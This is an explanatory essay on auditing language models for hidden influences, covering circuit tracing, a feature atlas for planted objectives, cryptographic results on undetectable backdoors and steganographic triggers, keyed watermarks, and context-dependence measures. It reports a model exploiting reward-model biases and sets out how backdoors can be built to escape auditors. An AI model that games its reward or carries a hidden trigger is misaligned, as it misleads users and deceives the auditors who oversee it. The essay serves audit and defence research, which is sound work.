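Internal access matters more when the influence does not come from a passage in the prefix. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to exploit known biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One such bias favored chocolate in recipes. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The prompt contained no line about chocolate that an outside auditor could delete to test for this influence. The graph showed a fairly weak path from features representing the biases and stronger paths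 from general cooking features, but suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

Circuit tracing leaves much unexplained. The researchers say it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder has no feature for the word. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs miss steps that work by changing where the network attends. One crucial step in giving the opposite of "small" seemed to work this way.

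### The same rhymes by another route

Not all models that write rhyming couplets seem to do it this way. Hanna and Ameisen studied five sizes of Qwen-3, an open family of models from Alibaba. The largest they traced, with 14 billion parameters, completed about 60% of couplets with a perfect rhyme. In its typical circuit, features that signal the approaching end of a line led the network to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. The model often identified the sound early but seldom built the line around a chosen word.

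They tested this by suppressing one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. So Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 can produce the same kind of output by different computations, which gives the many-computations argument some direct support.

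The same models did plan over shorter distances. When the 14-billion-parameter model continued "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", features for "accountant" were already active. Setting those features to zero made the model worse at producing "an" where it was correct, but barely affected its use of "a", the more common article.

The evidence on where planning happens is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the position test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find such circuits. In six of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked only at the last token before the rhyme, and in the seventh it worked one token earlier. Changing features at the line break mostly changed the first word of the next line.

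Jacopin had to find features by the words they promote, so the search could have missed a plan stored in another form. A further test, which didn't use transcoders, replaced every layer's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for another rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin thinks the results limit where the Haiku finding applies but don't refute it.

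Missing features also limit where the method can be used. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for comparable planning sites in code and cooking but could not apply the method there because the available transcoders had no distinct features for those subjects, even though the models may plan in both.

### Comparing a new model with a panel of known ones

Feature-based audits usually start over with each new model, because its features must be trained and labeled again. Wu and Che propose a reusable "reference feature atlas". They run the same text through four models and train one shared dictionary of 65,536 features to reconstruct the activations of all four at a chosen layer. Researchers need to interpret these features only once. To audit a fifth model, they run the same text through it and fit a linear map from the shared features to the new model's activations.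 A second, smaller dictionary describes the residual, which is the part of the activations that the map fails to reconstruct. If the new model has an unusual objective, features related to that objective should appear in the second dictionary.

To run a test with known answers, Wu and Che added small sets of extra weights to two models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. These weights made the models promote a fictional brand of mousse, defend Ptolemy's astronomy of epicycles, or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Wu and Che then ranked the residual features by how much more active they were in transcripts showing the planted behaviour than in ordinary ones. A feature for the planted objective came first in every run. On Mistral, the average rank was 12 for a dictionary trained on Mistral alone and 9 for one trained on both Mistral and Llama. Suppressing the top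 six residual features while the model generated text cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none. Suppressing them only while the model processed the prompt had no effect.

The comparison favours the atlas, but it began with transcripts in which the behaviour was already visible. An auditor could notice the mousse recommendations just by reading them. The experiment shows that the method can connect a known behaviour to internal features, which is easier than discovering an unsuspected one. Other studies have compared auditing tools on that harder task. What counts as normal also depends on the four reference models. If they all favoured coffee, a fifth model that did the same would not stand out.

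The atlas leaves 31% to 53% of the variance in activations unexplained for models in the panel, and 59% for Mistral and 73% for Qwen when each is left out. An appendix reports only 12% unexplained for a modified Mistral on neutral text, so the figure seems to vary a good deal with the set-up. Replacing the left-out Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction shifted its next-token distributions by a KL divergence of 1.25 nats, more than six times the coffee sponsor's effect in the drinks example. The second dictionary is meant to describe this remainder, and in the planted tests it left only about 6% of the remainder's variance unexplained. But the remainder contains everything the panel fails to capture, and most of that may be unrelated to a hidden objective.

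### How outputs validate internal readings

Auditors who work from outputs can reply that researchers use outputs to confirm internal readings. Lindsey and colleagues largely agree. Their graphs describe a substitute network, and some internal effects of their interventions match the graph automatically because of how the technique works, so they treat changes in the original model's output as the most important validation. By this standard, a feature labelled "coffee sponsor" would not be evidence of a dependence if it never changed an output under any intervention. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that querying a system shows how it would behave in practice, and treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit.

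The reply shows that outputs are necessary evidence, but not that ordinary queries are sufficient. Researchers obtained the outputs that confirmed the "rabbit" features by changing the network's activations. An auditor who can only edit the prefix may be unable to make the same change. An auditor with internal access can make more comparisons and use the attribution graph to help choose which to try.

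Those comparisons can also mislead, because a strong enough intervention may force an output that the network would not normally produce by that route. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activations of some rhyme features by −3 and others by 7. In the atlas experiment, the planted behaviour still appeared in 59% of answers at one strength and vanished two settings later. Wu and Che warn that such interventions can make answers generic. Random features are a useful check. When Jacopin injected them, they too had their greatest effect at the last token before the rhyme, which suggests that this position reflects where interventions are most effective more than where the model chooses its rhyme. But in the two combinations where the chosen features changed the text, their effect was at least a hundred times larger than that of any random feature.

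A search that finds nothing inside the network is much weaker evidence than a successful intervention. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because the methods could easily have missed the relevant computation.

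## The case that output tests cannot rule out a hidden dependence

The sceptical view of output tests rests on mathematical results about when more tests would fail to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger were common enough, more tests would eventually find it.

### How many tests a rare condition requires

Srivastava (2026), in the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger prompts. Triggers make up a share ε of the test prompts and a larger share δ of the prompts in real use. L measures how much more harm the model does on triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an auditor draws m test prompts at random, then for any method of estimating the harm in real use there is a model on which the expected error is at least

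(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the drinks assistant's trigger is a phrase that occurs in one test prompt in a million but in a tenth of real conversations, and that L is 1. After 100,000 test prompts, there is a 90% chance that the auditor hasn't seen the phrase. The bound is 0.023, so no method can guarantee an expected error below 2.3 percentage points. The auditor would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. Token probabilities don't help, because the proof assumes that the two models' output distributions are identical on prompts without the trigger.

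The result depends heavily on the gap between testing and use. Srivastava's examples involve no sabotage, such as a self-driving car that is tested on data with little snow and sold to someone in a snowy region. An auditor who thinks of snow can test for it, and one who samples prompts from real use will find it anyway.

The bound is much weaker for an auditor who can choose any prompts. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible prompts, so users rarely encounter it either. With the same numbers, the guaranteed error falls to about 2 in 10 million. To make a trigger common in use and still hide it from a determined tester, Srivastava needs someone who knows a secret. Given a trapdoor one-way function (easy to compute, but hard to reverse without the secret), that person can set off the behaviour every time, while an efficient tester without the secret does almost no better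 than guessing.

The preprint also proves that internal access helps, but the comparison is uneven because Srivastava's definition of white-box access also lets the auditor draw prompts from real use. With a probe that identifies triggers and non-triggers correctly 90% of the time, about 62,000 prompts are enough to estimate the harm to within 5 points with 95% confidence. An auditor could reach the same accuracy without looking inside the model by running it on about 740 prompts from real use and scoring the harm in each answer.

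### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, put the secret into the model during training. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier with a backdoor, and anyone who holds the key can change any application very slightly to get the decision they want.

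The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures, an honest one and one that also produces a backdoor key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from an auditor with unlimited time.

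In the black-box version, the auditor can query the classifier but cannot look at how it works. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier without such an auditor feasibly detecting it, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Even if the auditor can also query the clean original, they cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the backdoored copy. Seeing examples of backdoored inputs doesn't help the auditor make new ones, a property called non-replicability.

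This assumption is among the safest in cryptography. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the black-box result needs only one-way functions. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate for such a function. As with the lists of primes, an auditor who could reliably find the backdoor could also break the cryptography.

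In the white-box version, the auditor receives the complete network and still cannot tell whether it contains a backdoor. This guarantee is much stronger, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose features come largely from random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one kind of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

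The white-box result has a weakness that emerged later. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, mentions "technical issues" with the 2022 paper in his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, and Bogdanov and colleagues identify one. In the construction based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better than the key holder's. The tampering is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner no special power. An auditor who tested that network for ordinary weaknesses could find some as serious as the planted one.

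### From classifiers to language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box result to deep networks and then to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that developers obfuscate their networks before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, then any training procedure followed by obfuscation admits a backdoor that is non-replicable and that an auditor with the weights cannot detect.

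The backdoored classifier responds to tiny numerical changes in its input, which words don't allow. To extend the argument to language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. The drinks assistant's trigger would then be spread over the wording of a normal question about hot drinks, and an auditor who read the whole transcript might not notice it.

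The paper calls its constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues agree that they are far too inefficient to use. The theorem shows that the backdoored model is hard to tell from an honest model that has been through the same obfuscation, so a regulator could avoid this situation in practice by refusing to accept obfuscated networks.

Bogdanov and colleagues removed the need for obfuscation but added other restrictions. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into a smaller number m. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. For such networks the backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, so even an auditor with unlimited computing time can do only slightly better than guessing. The auditor's advantage is on the order of √(m/n), or about 1% when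 a million inputs are compressed to 100 numbers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This backdoor also lets the key holder make a large change to any input while leaving the output almost unchanged, so the key reveals a surprising *lack* of dependence. For example, a bank's classifier might give nearly the same output for two very different applicants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair.

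| Theorem | What the auditor gets | Models covered | What undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Queries | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Hard lattice problems or planted clique |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Architecture and weights | Networks that their makers obfuscate | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
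| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other constraints | Nothing about computing power |

### How a secret key can choose the token

A secret can also enter through the sampler. Keyed sampling watermarks text by replacing the sampler's random numbers with numbers calculated from a secret key, usually together with the last few tokens. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recalculate them later and check whether a text follows them.

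Wang and Shang (2025) use one such rule, which goes back to Aaronson, in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*. Every token j has a probability pⱼ from the model and a keyed number uⱼ between 0 and 1. The sampler picks the token with the largest value of

ln(uⱼ) / pⱼ

Suppose the assistant has written "I recommend" and gives tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4. The key produces 0.5 for tea and 0.7 for coffee.

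| | Probability | Keyed number | ln(u) / p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.693 / 0.6 = −1.16 |
| Coffee | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.357 / 0.4 = −0.89 |

The value for "coffee" is larger, so the assistant writes "coffee". It will do so every time it has this key and these preceding tokens, even though the model assigns "tea" a higher probability.

Averaged over all keys, however, the probabilities match the model's exactly. If coffee's number is v, tea wins whenever its own number exceeds v^1.5. For v = 0.7 the threshold is 0.586, so tea's 0.5 was too low. Tea's chance of winning is therefore 1 − v^1.5, and averaging this over all values of v from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. The written token depends on the key, but the model's next-token distribution and the average over keys do not.

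This holds only if whoever sets the key picks it at random. A dishonest operator could try several keys and keep one that produces "coffee" after the most common questions. For any single prefix, four keys in ten would produce "coffee".

To detect the watermark, the key holder averages the numbers assigned to the written tokens. The average is about 0.5 in text written without the key. Under this rule, the number for a token chosen with probability p averages 1/(1 + p), which is 0.63 for tea and 0.71 for coffee. After about 50 choices with similar probabilities, the average should be about four standard errors above 0.5. The check requires the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities.

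Keyed sampling is now in wide use. In his August 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson reports that Anthropic has begun to watermark Claude's text with a method based on Google's SynthID, which builds on the scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. Anthropic explains that Claude's words "are still random" but can now be checked against the key. The choice of words therefore depends partly on a key that users cannot see.

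### Distortion-free and undetectable watermarks

A watermark can preserve the output probabilities on average and still be detectable through repeated queries. If the keyed numbers depend only on the key and the preceding tokens, the drinks assistant will answer "coffee" every time someone asks it the same question. With ordinary sampling, the chance of twenty identical answers in twenty tries is about 1 in 27,000.

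Wang and Shang distinguish distortion-free watermarks from undetectable ones by what a tester may do. A watermark is distortion-free if no tester can efficiently recognise it from a single text, even with unlimited queries to the unwatermarked model. In the perfect case, each text's probability averaged over keys equals its original probability. A watermark is undetectable if it also withstands repeated queries to the watermarked model, with prompts the tester chooses. Every undetectable watermark is distortion-free, but the reverse doesn't hold. Wang and Shang count Aaronson's original scheme among those that repeated queries can expose.

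Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) introduced the stronger notion in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* and proved that such watermarks exist if one-way functions do. This is a black-box impossibility result much like the one for classifiers, because an auditor who can only collect text cannot efficiently detect whether a key is in use, whatever prompts they choose. It is less clear how well commercial watermarks meet that standard. Wang and Shang consider none of the earlier undetectable schemes practical, and according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, Anthropic has not published the technical details of its watermark.

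Both kinds of watermark need entropy, meaning uncertainty about the next token. If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.99, a sampler that preserves the average must write "tea" under 99% of keys. The key then has very little influence, and the number belonging to "tea" averages 0.503, which is almost impossible to tell from 0.5. Aaronson gives the example of the token after "2+2=", where a watermark has no uncertainty to use. The same limit applies to Claude, whose watermark may not be detectable in very short or narrowly factual passages.

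How much entropy a watermarking scheme needs depends partly on how much editing the watermark must survive. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, explain that the scheme of Christ and colleagues works with very little entropy but requires long blocks of text to stay unchanged. Later schemes tolerate edits throughout the text, but many of the tokens must have entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 16 bits. Mazor and colleagues reduce the requirement to one bit in a constant fraction of tokens, although their guarantee covers mainly random edits. The nearly even choice between tea and coffee has 0.97 bits, just under that requirement.

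This also limits what a keyed sampler could hide. A random key can determine the choice only where the model gives more than one option a substantial probability, so it can't make the assistant recommend coffee where the model almost always recommends tea.

### What the auditor's own random numbers remove

An auditor with access to token probabilities can generate text without using the operator's key. The auditor reads 0.6 for "tea" and 0.4 for "coffee" from the network, draws one of them with their own random numbers, and does the same at every later step. Aaronson says his scheme changes only how the sampler uses the probabilities, so the operator's keyed numbers play no part in the resulting text. The auditor doesn't need to know that there is a watermark.

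This requires a service that reports the network's actual probabilities and lets the auditor continue from any prefix. If the auditor starts from a transcript that the service wrote earlier, the key will have influenced its tokens, but the auditor can see those tokens. If the auditor gets only sampled text, varying the wording of the question should help, because different preceding tokens lead to different keyed numbers, and their effects tend to average out.

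Auditors who sample with their own random numbers do not remove an influence in the weights. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) describes a watermark for models that anyone can download and run with their own sampler. The watermark's key determines small changes to some of the network's parameters, called biases, so the probabilities themselves carry the pattern. Someone with the original model could compare its probabilities with those of the altered model, but most auditors have only the altered model.

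A backdoor is even harder to detect. Unless the prefix contains the trigger, the auditor reads and samples from the same probabilities that a model without the backdoor would give. The trigger changes those probabilities, and sampling from them then reproduces the planted behaviour. Using a separate sampler doesn't help, because the auditor still has to find a prefix that contains the trigger.

### How far the theorems reach

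Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. That follows if the trainer is willing and able to use their methods. Their theorems show that someone can deliberately build a model with a backdoor that efficient tests will miss. They don't show that ordinary training produces such a backdoor, or that one planted by cruder means will escape detection. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the training data would probably not achieve white-box undetectability, since existing statistical defences can detect its traces. Experiments are needed to determine whether auditors can find behaviours that researchers plant through ordinary training.

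The work of Bogdanov and colleagues partly weakens the distinction between deliberate and accidental cases. Even if its trainer was honest, every network that meets their constraints contains pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs that no efficient algorithm can find. If the trainer was honest, however, nobody has a key for finding these pairs. The constraints also require a particular kind of fixed random first layer, which a typical language model doesn't have.

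Auditors also can't expect an efficient general method for ruling out a dependence by examining the weights. Aaronson points out that deciding whether some input makes a given network produce a certain output is NP-hard, so almost all computer scientists expect no efficient method to work for every network. This result doesn't assume a dishonest builder, but it concerns the worst case, so a method could still succeed on the networks people train.

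An undetectable backdoor would have a serious commercial drawback for the coffee company. Under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, inputs that trigger it must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. To sway thousands of customers, the company needs a trigger that occurs in their questions, but an auditor who samples those questions will then encounter it too. The company could avoid this only by having someone add the trigger to customers' prompts, perhaps through a partner's website. Even then, an auditor who tested prompts as they arrived at the model, instead of writing new ones, would capture the trigger without having to recognise it.

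If detection fails, a buyer can still try to prevent or disable a backdoor. The white-box constructions for simple networks tamper only with random numbers, so the buyer could supply those numbers and require proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only when the buyer is paying for computing power and already knows how to train the model. They also show that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how much the key holder changes them. Aaronson notes that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable, and leaves open how to define an unremovable one.

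## How much of a long context the next token depends on

An auditor may face a prefix that is too long to read closely, like the two-hundred-page product catalogue with one sentence about coffee in it. If the next token depended only on the last few dozen words, the auditor could ignore nearly all of the catalogue. Several studies suggest that recent words are usually enough to predict the next one, but these studies weight trivial and decisive steps equally.

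### Cutting the prefix short

To measure how much of the context a next-token prediction depends on, researchers compare the model's output distribution given the full prefix with its distribution given only the most recent tokens. They try the last 32 tokens, then the last 48 and so on, until the two distributions are close enough. Studies define "close enough" differently, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

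The method predates today's models. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2018 that language models were sensitive mainly to the most recent text. Sun and colleagues found in 2021 that only a small fraction of tokens became easier to predict when the model could see more than about 2,000 tokens.

Deleting the older text changes the position of every remaining token, which can itself affect the output. Vakilian and colleagues therefore keep the whole input and use a mask to stop the network from attending to the older part. The mask has to apply to every recent token, not just the last one, because otherwise the recent tokens' keys and values would still contain information from the older text.

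### When the last 96 tokens are enough

Vakilian and colleagues define the minimal context length (MCL) of a step by checking the model's prediction against the word that actually comes next in a document. For a prefix s followed by the token t,

MCL(s | t) = the smallest ℓ for which the last ℓ tokens make t the most probable token, at least 0.2 ahead of the runner-up

They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B. The shorter texts were Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages, cut to 1,000 tokens. The longer ones were US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. From each of the six collections they took 100 documents and 100 prefixes per document, keeping only those where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently.

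Of the sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from the long documents, 75% to 80% needed at most the last 96 tokens to predict the next one. The pattern held in seven other languages, in mathematics, medicine and computer code, and in a reasoning model's written reasoning. Whole words, first pieces of words and later pieces all needed similar amounts of context, so the pattern does not appear to result from later pieces being easy to predict, as "ments" is after "establish".

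The MCL measures how much text the model needs to guess the right word, which can be far less than the text that influences its probabilities. Suppose the model gives tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4 when it sees only the last 96 tokens, but tea 0.95 and coffee 0.05 when it sees the full prefix. If the next word is "tea", the MCL is at most 96, because tea already leads by 0.2. Yet the earlier text changes the probabilities by a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.31, more than the coffee sponsor's 0.21.

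### Matching the whole distribution

The distribution-aware version, DaMCL, asks how much recent text reproduces the model's full set of probabilities:

DaMCL(s, ε) = the smallest ℓ for which d( P(· | last ℓ tokens), P(· | s) ) ≤ ε

Here d is the Jensen-Shannon distance, and the sampler's settings, such as top-p, apply to both distributions before the comparison. The definition doesn't use the actual next token, so an auditor can apply it while a model is writing. For Llama-3, far fewer steps pass this test:

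| Text | Recent tokens allowed | Enough by MCL | Enough by DaMCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | 64 | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 78% | 32% |

Vakilian and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. If the full prefix gives tea a probability of 0.6, a threshold of 0.2 still counts a shortened prefix as a match when it gives tea only 0.32. A threshold of 0.1 allows a fall to 0.46. The coffee company's instruction, at 0.21, is just above the 0.2 threshold. A slightly milder instruction could change more than a quarter of all recommendations, and the prefix without it would still count as a match at 0.2.

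At a distance threshold of 0.2, most steps still match with a short stretch of recent text. At 0.1, the distribution of lengths is flatter and partly U-shaped, with many steps matching on little text and many others only on almost the whole prefix. The sampler explains some of this difference. Under greedy decoding, each distribution has a single token, so the distance is either 0 or 0.83 and both thresholds give the same result. When a sampler keeps many tokens, many probabilities have to agree closely, which is harder under the stricter threshold.

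The rise at the far end is also partly a product of the measure. The distance is always zero once the whole prefix is restored, so every step that hasn't matched before then is counted in the last group. Vakilian and colleagues attribute the U shape mainly to short sequences, and found much less of it in documents of more than 7,000 tokens. A step that needs "nearly everything" may therefore need only 200 tokens, so the U shape is weak evidence that a typical step depends on text thousands of tokens away.

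### What an average leaves out

Suppose the coffee company's instruction comes at the start of a 6,000-token prefix, and the assistant writes a 400-token answer. At the step where the assistant names the drink, the instruction raises the probability of "coffee" from 0.4 to 0.7. The instruction has no direct effect at the other 399 steps, where the last 96 tokens are enough to predict the next token.

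| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps for which the last 96 tokens are enough | 399 of 400, or 99.75% |
| Average KL divergence per step | 0.18 / 400 = 0.0005 nats |
| Rise in perplexity if the instruction is removed | 0.05% |
| Answers that recommend coffee | 40% without the instruction, 70% with it |

The first three results make the instruction look negligible, although it changes three recommendations in ten.

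The MCL could miss the decisive step. In 30% of the sponsored answers, the assistant writes "tea" even though coffee is more probable. The model's top prediction is then wrong, so the step drops out of the sample. Steps where the two leading options are nearly tied also drop out, although a small push could change the outcome there. Vakilian and colleagues filter the steps this way to study language without the models' mistakes getting in the way. Their documents are also ordinary prose without an operator's instructions, so the 75% to 80% figure is weak evidence of how far back an assistant looks when it follows a system prompt.

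Shortening the prefix also keeps the recent tokens fixed, so it measures only direct effects and misses any influence that passes through the word "coffee".

Averaging causes the same problem in evaluations of long-context models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model can make a confident mistake on a text while its average log-perplexity comes arbitrarily close to zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on long texts is a poor measure of how well models understand them. LongPPL, a measure from Fang and colleagues, does better by counting only the "key tokens" that become much easier to predict when distant text is included.

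*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to label the tokens in 10,000 sequences from government reports, nearly all 32,768 tokens long. A token counted as key if its probability was above about 14% with the full text and more than 7.4 times lower with only the last 4,096 tokens. Only 1.42% of tokens qualified. Another 25.20% were also easy to predict but had a higher probability with the recent text alone, and the rest fell into neither group. The number of key tokens per sequence ranged from 6 to 7,127, which is more than a fifth of the text.

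This test is demanding enough to exclude "coffee" as a key token, since the coffee sponsor multiplies its probability by only 1.75. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) instead counts any improvement, however small. It found that doubling the context, from starting lengths of 2,000 tokens or more, made over 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. Some tokens became harder to predict, but fewer than became easier. The two results are compatible, since distant text can help many tokens slightly and a few tokens greatly.

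Averaging over only the key tokens doesn't fully solve the auditor's problem either. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that LongPPL was often unstable on texts with fewer than ten key tokens. A transcript with one decisive word falls into this group, so the auditor needs to examine individual steps.

### Flagging the steps that need distant text

Vakilian and colleagues propose a detector that marks a step as needing distant text when its long-short distribution shift (LSDS) exceeds a chosen threshold. LSDS is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the next-token distribution given only the last 32 tokens and the one given the full prefix, usually with top-p set to 0.9. For a model that is already generating text, computing LSDS takes one extra run on 32 tokens, which added about 6% to 8% to the running time at 6,000 tokens.

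In one check, a random six-digit number was hidden in a document and the model was asked for it at the end. The distance between the model's predictions from the full prefix and from a shortened one was mostly high when the number was far from the end and mostly low when it was within the last 32 tokens. On natural text, a step was labelled "long" if the full prefix raised the log probability of the actual next token by more than 2 and the token was then fairly probable. Across the three models, a distance threshold of 0.6 caught 80% to 90% of the long steps and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% to 10% of the short ones.

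However, long steps are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. In a more detailed test with Mistral on 5,000 prefixes of 100 to 1,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.55 caught 95% of long steps and flagged 11% of short ones. Those rates, with the reported precision of 30%, imply that about 48 of every 1,000 steps were long. The detector would find 46 of them and raise about 109 false alarms. Its accuracy was 89%, whereas labelling every step "short" would have been about 95% accurate.

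Some of the false alarms may reflect real dependences. The labels are based only on the token that appeared in the document, while the detector compares the probabilities of all possible tokens. If distant text made "coffee" much more likely but the next word in the document was "tea", the label would be "short" even though the distribution had changed a lot.

Missed cases are a more serious problem for an audit. The sponsor example's score of 0.21 is far below the 0.55 threshold, and even an instruction that raised the probability of "coffee" from 0.4 to 1 would score only 0.52. A high threshold detects steps where recent text alone makes the right token very unlikely, such as a six-digit number, but misses steps where an instruction shifts the choice between two plausible options.

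An auditor could use a lower threshold and check more steps by hand. Vakilian and colleagues use 0.1225, low enough to flag the sponsor, in a text-generation method called TaBoo. At flagged steps, TaBoo boosts tokens that the full prefix has made more probable. Compared with ordinary sampling, it raised average scores for all four models on the question-answering sets they tested. For example, Qwen2-7B's score on questions about stories rose from 33.6 to 38.5. So comparing a short prefix with the full one can pick out useful information at low thresholds too, but the gains don't measure how many false alarms an auditor would face.

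### How dependence grows with the length of a text

Most steps may need little distant text while the total amount of dependence still grows. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, measured this with the mutual information between two neighbouring blocks of text, X and Y:

I(X; Y) = average of [ log P(Y | X) − log P(Y) ]

The mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text is the average increase in the second block's log-probability when the first block is included as context. By the chain rule, it is the sum of the average increases at each token of the second block. If each token depended only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, this sum would level off as the blocks grew, because only the text near the boundary would contribute.

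Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the mutual information between two blocks of text in old books and Wikipedia articles. For one estimate, they scored the second block with nothing before it. For the other, they scored it after an unrelated first block. Both estimates kept growing over thousands of tokens, roughly as L^β for a text of length L. When they split the text into unequal parts, β ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. With β at 0.7, the parts of a text ten times as long share about five times as much information, but only half as much per token.

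Correlations between single tokens can overstate how much context the next token depends on. Chen and colleagues describe a text in which every token repeats the previous one. Any two tokens are perfectly correlated, however far apart, but predicting each token requires only the one before it. The mutual information between blocks stays constant as the text gets longer, which correctly indicates that the extra length adds no further dependence.

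They also prove that the mutual information a model can capture is limited by the size of its memory of the past. A transformer's cache grows with the text, but some other networks compress the past into a fixed-size memory. In their experiments on books, the smallest GPT-2 and a similar-sized Mamba, which has fixed memory, performed about equally early in a text, but GPT-2 did better later.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the average improbability of the next token in web text kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. In poetry, the fall did seem to level off. About half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty came from a growing group of tokens that became almost certain, and the other half came from small reductions spread over the rest.

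Scheibner and colleagues see this as evidence of direct dependence over long distances, but they discuss another explanation. A long text might gradually reveal its subject, making every later word slightly easier to predict. In that case, no single distant passage would matter much. Tests that score particular passages address this possibility more directly.

### Current models and much longer contexts

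The truncation results come from small models and prefixes of a few thousand tokens, whereas some commercial models now accept about a million. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on long tasks in programming, research and document analysis. They compacted the history frequently to keep contexts short, commonly between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens, and reported little or no loss of accuracy.

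Compaction, unlike truncation, carries distant information forward in condensed form. If a summary notes that the shop wants to promote coffee, the original instruction can still influence the answer after it has left the context. Belcak and colleagues also store long inputs outside the context and let the model read parts of them as needed. Their result shows that these models can do without most of the original wording at any one step, but their answers may still depend on it. The probabilities could also change even if accuracy stays the same.

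Other tasks require information from far back. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions about large collections of documents. With 128,000 tokens of context, GPT-5 scored 82.02 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19, which they could hardly have done using only the last 96 tokens. At a million tokens, Gemini's score fell to 50.73. The drop suggests that a model may use text poorly even when it fits in its context window, but a score for complete answers can't show which parts of the context each step depended on.

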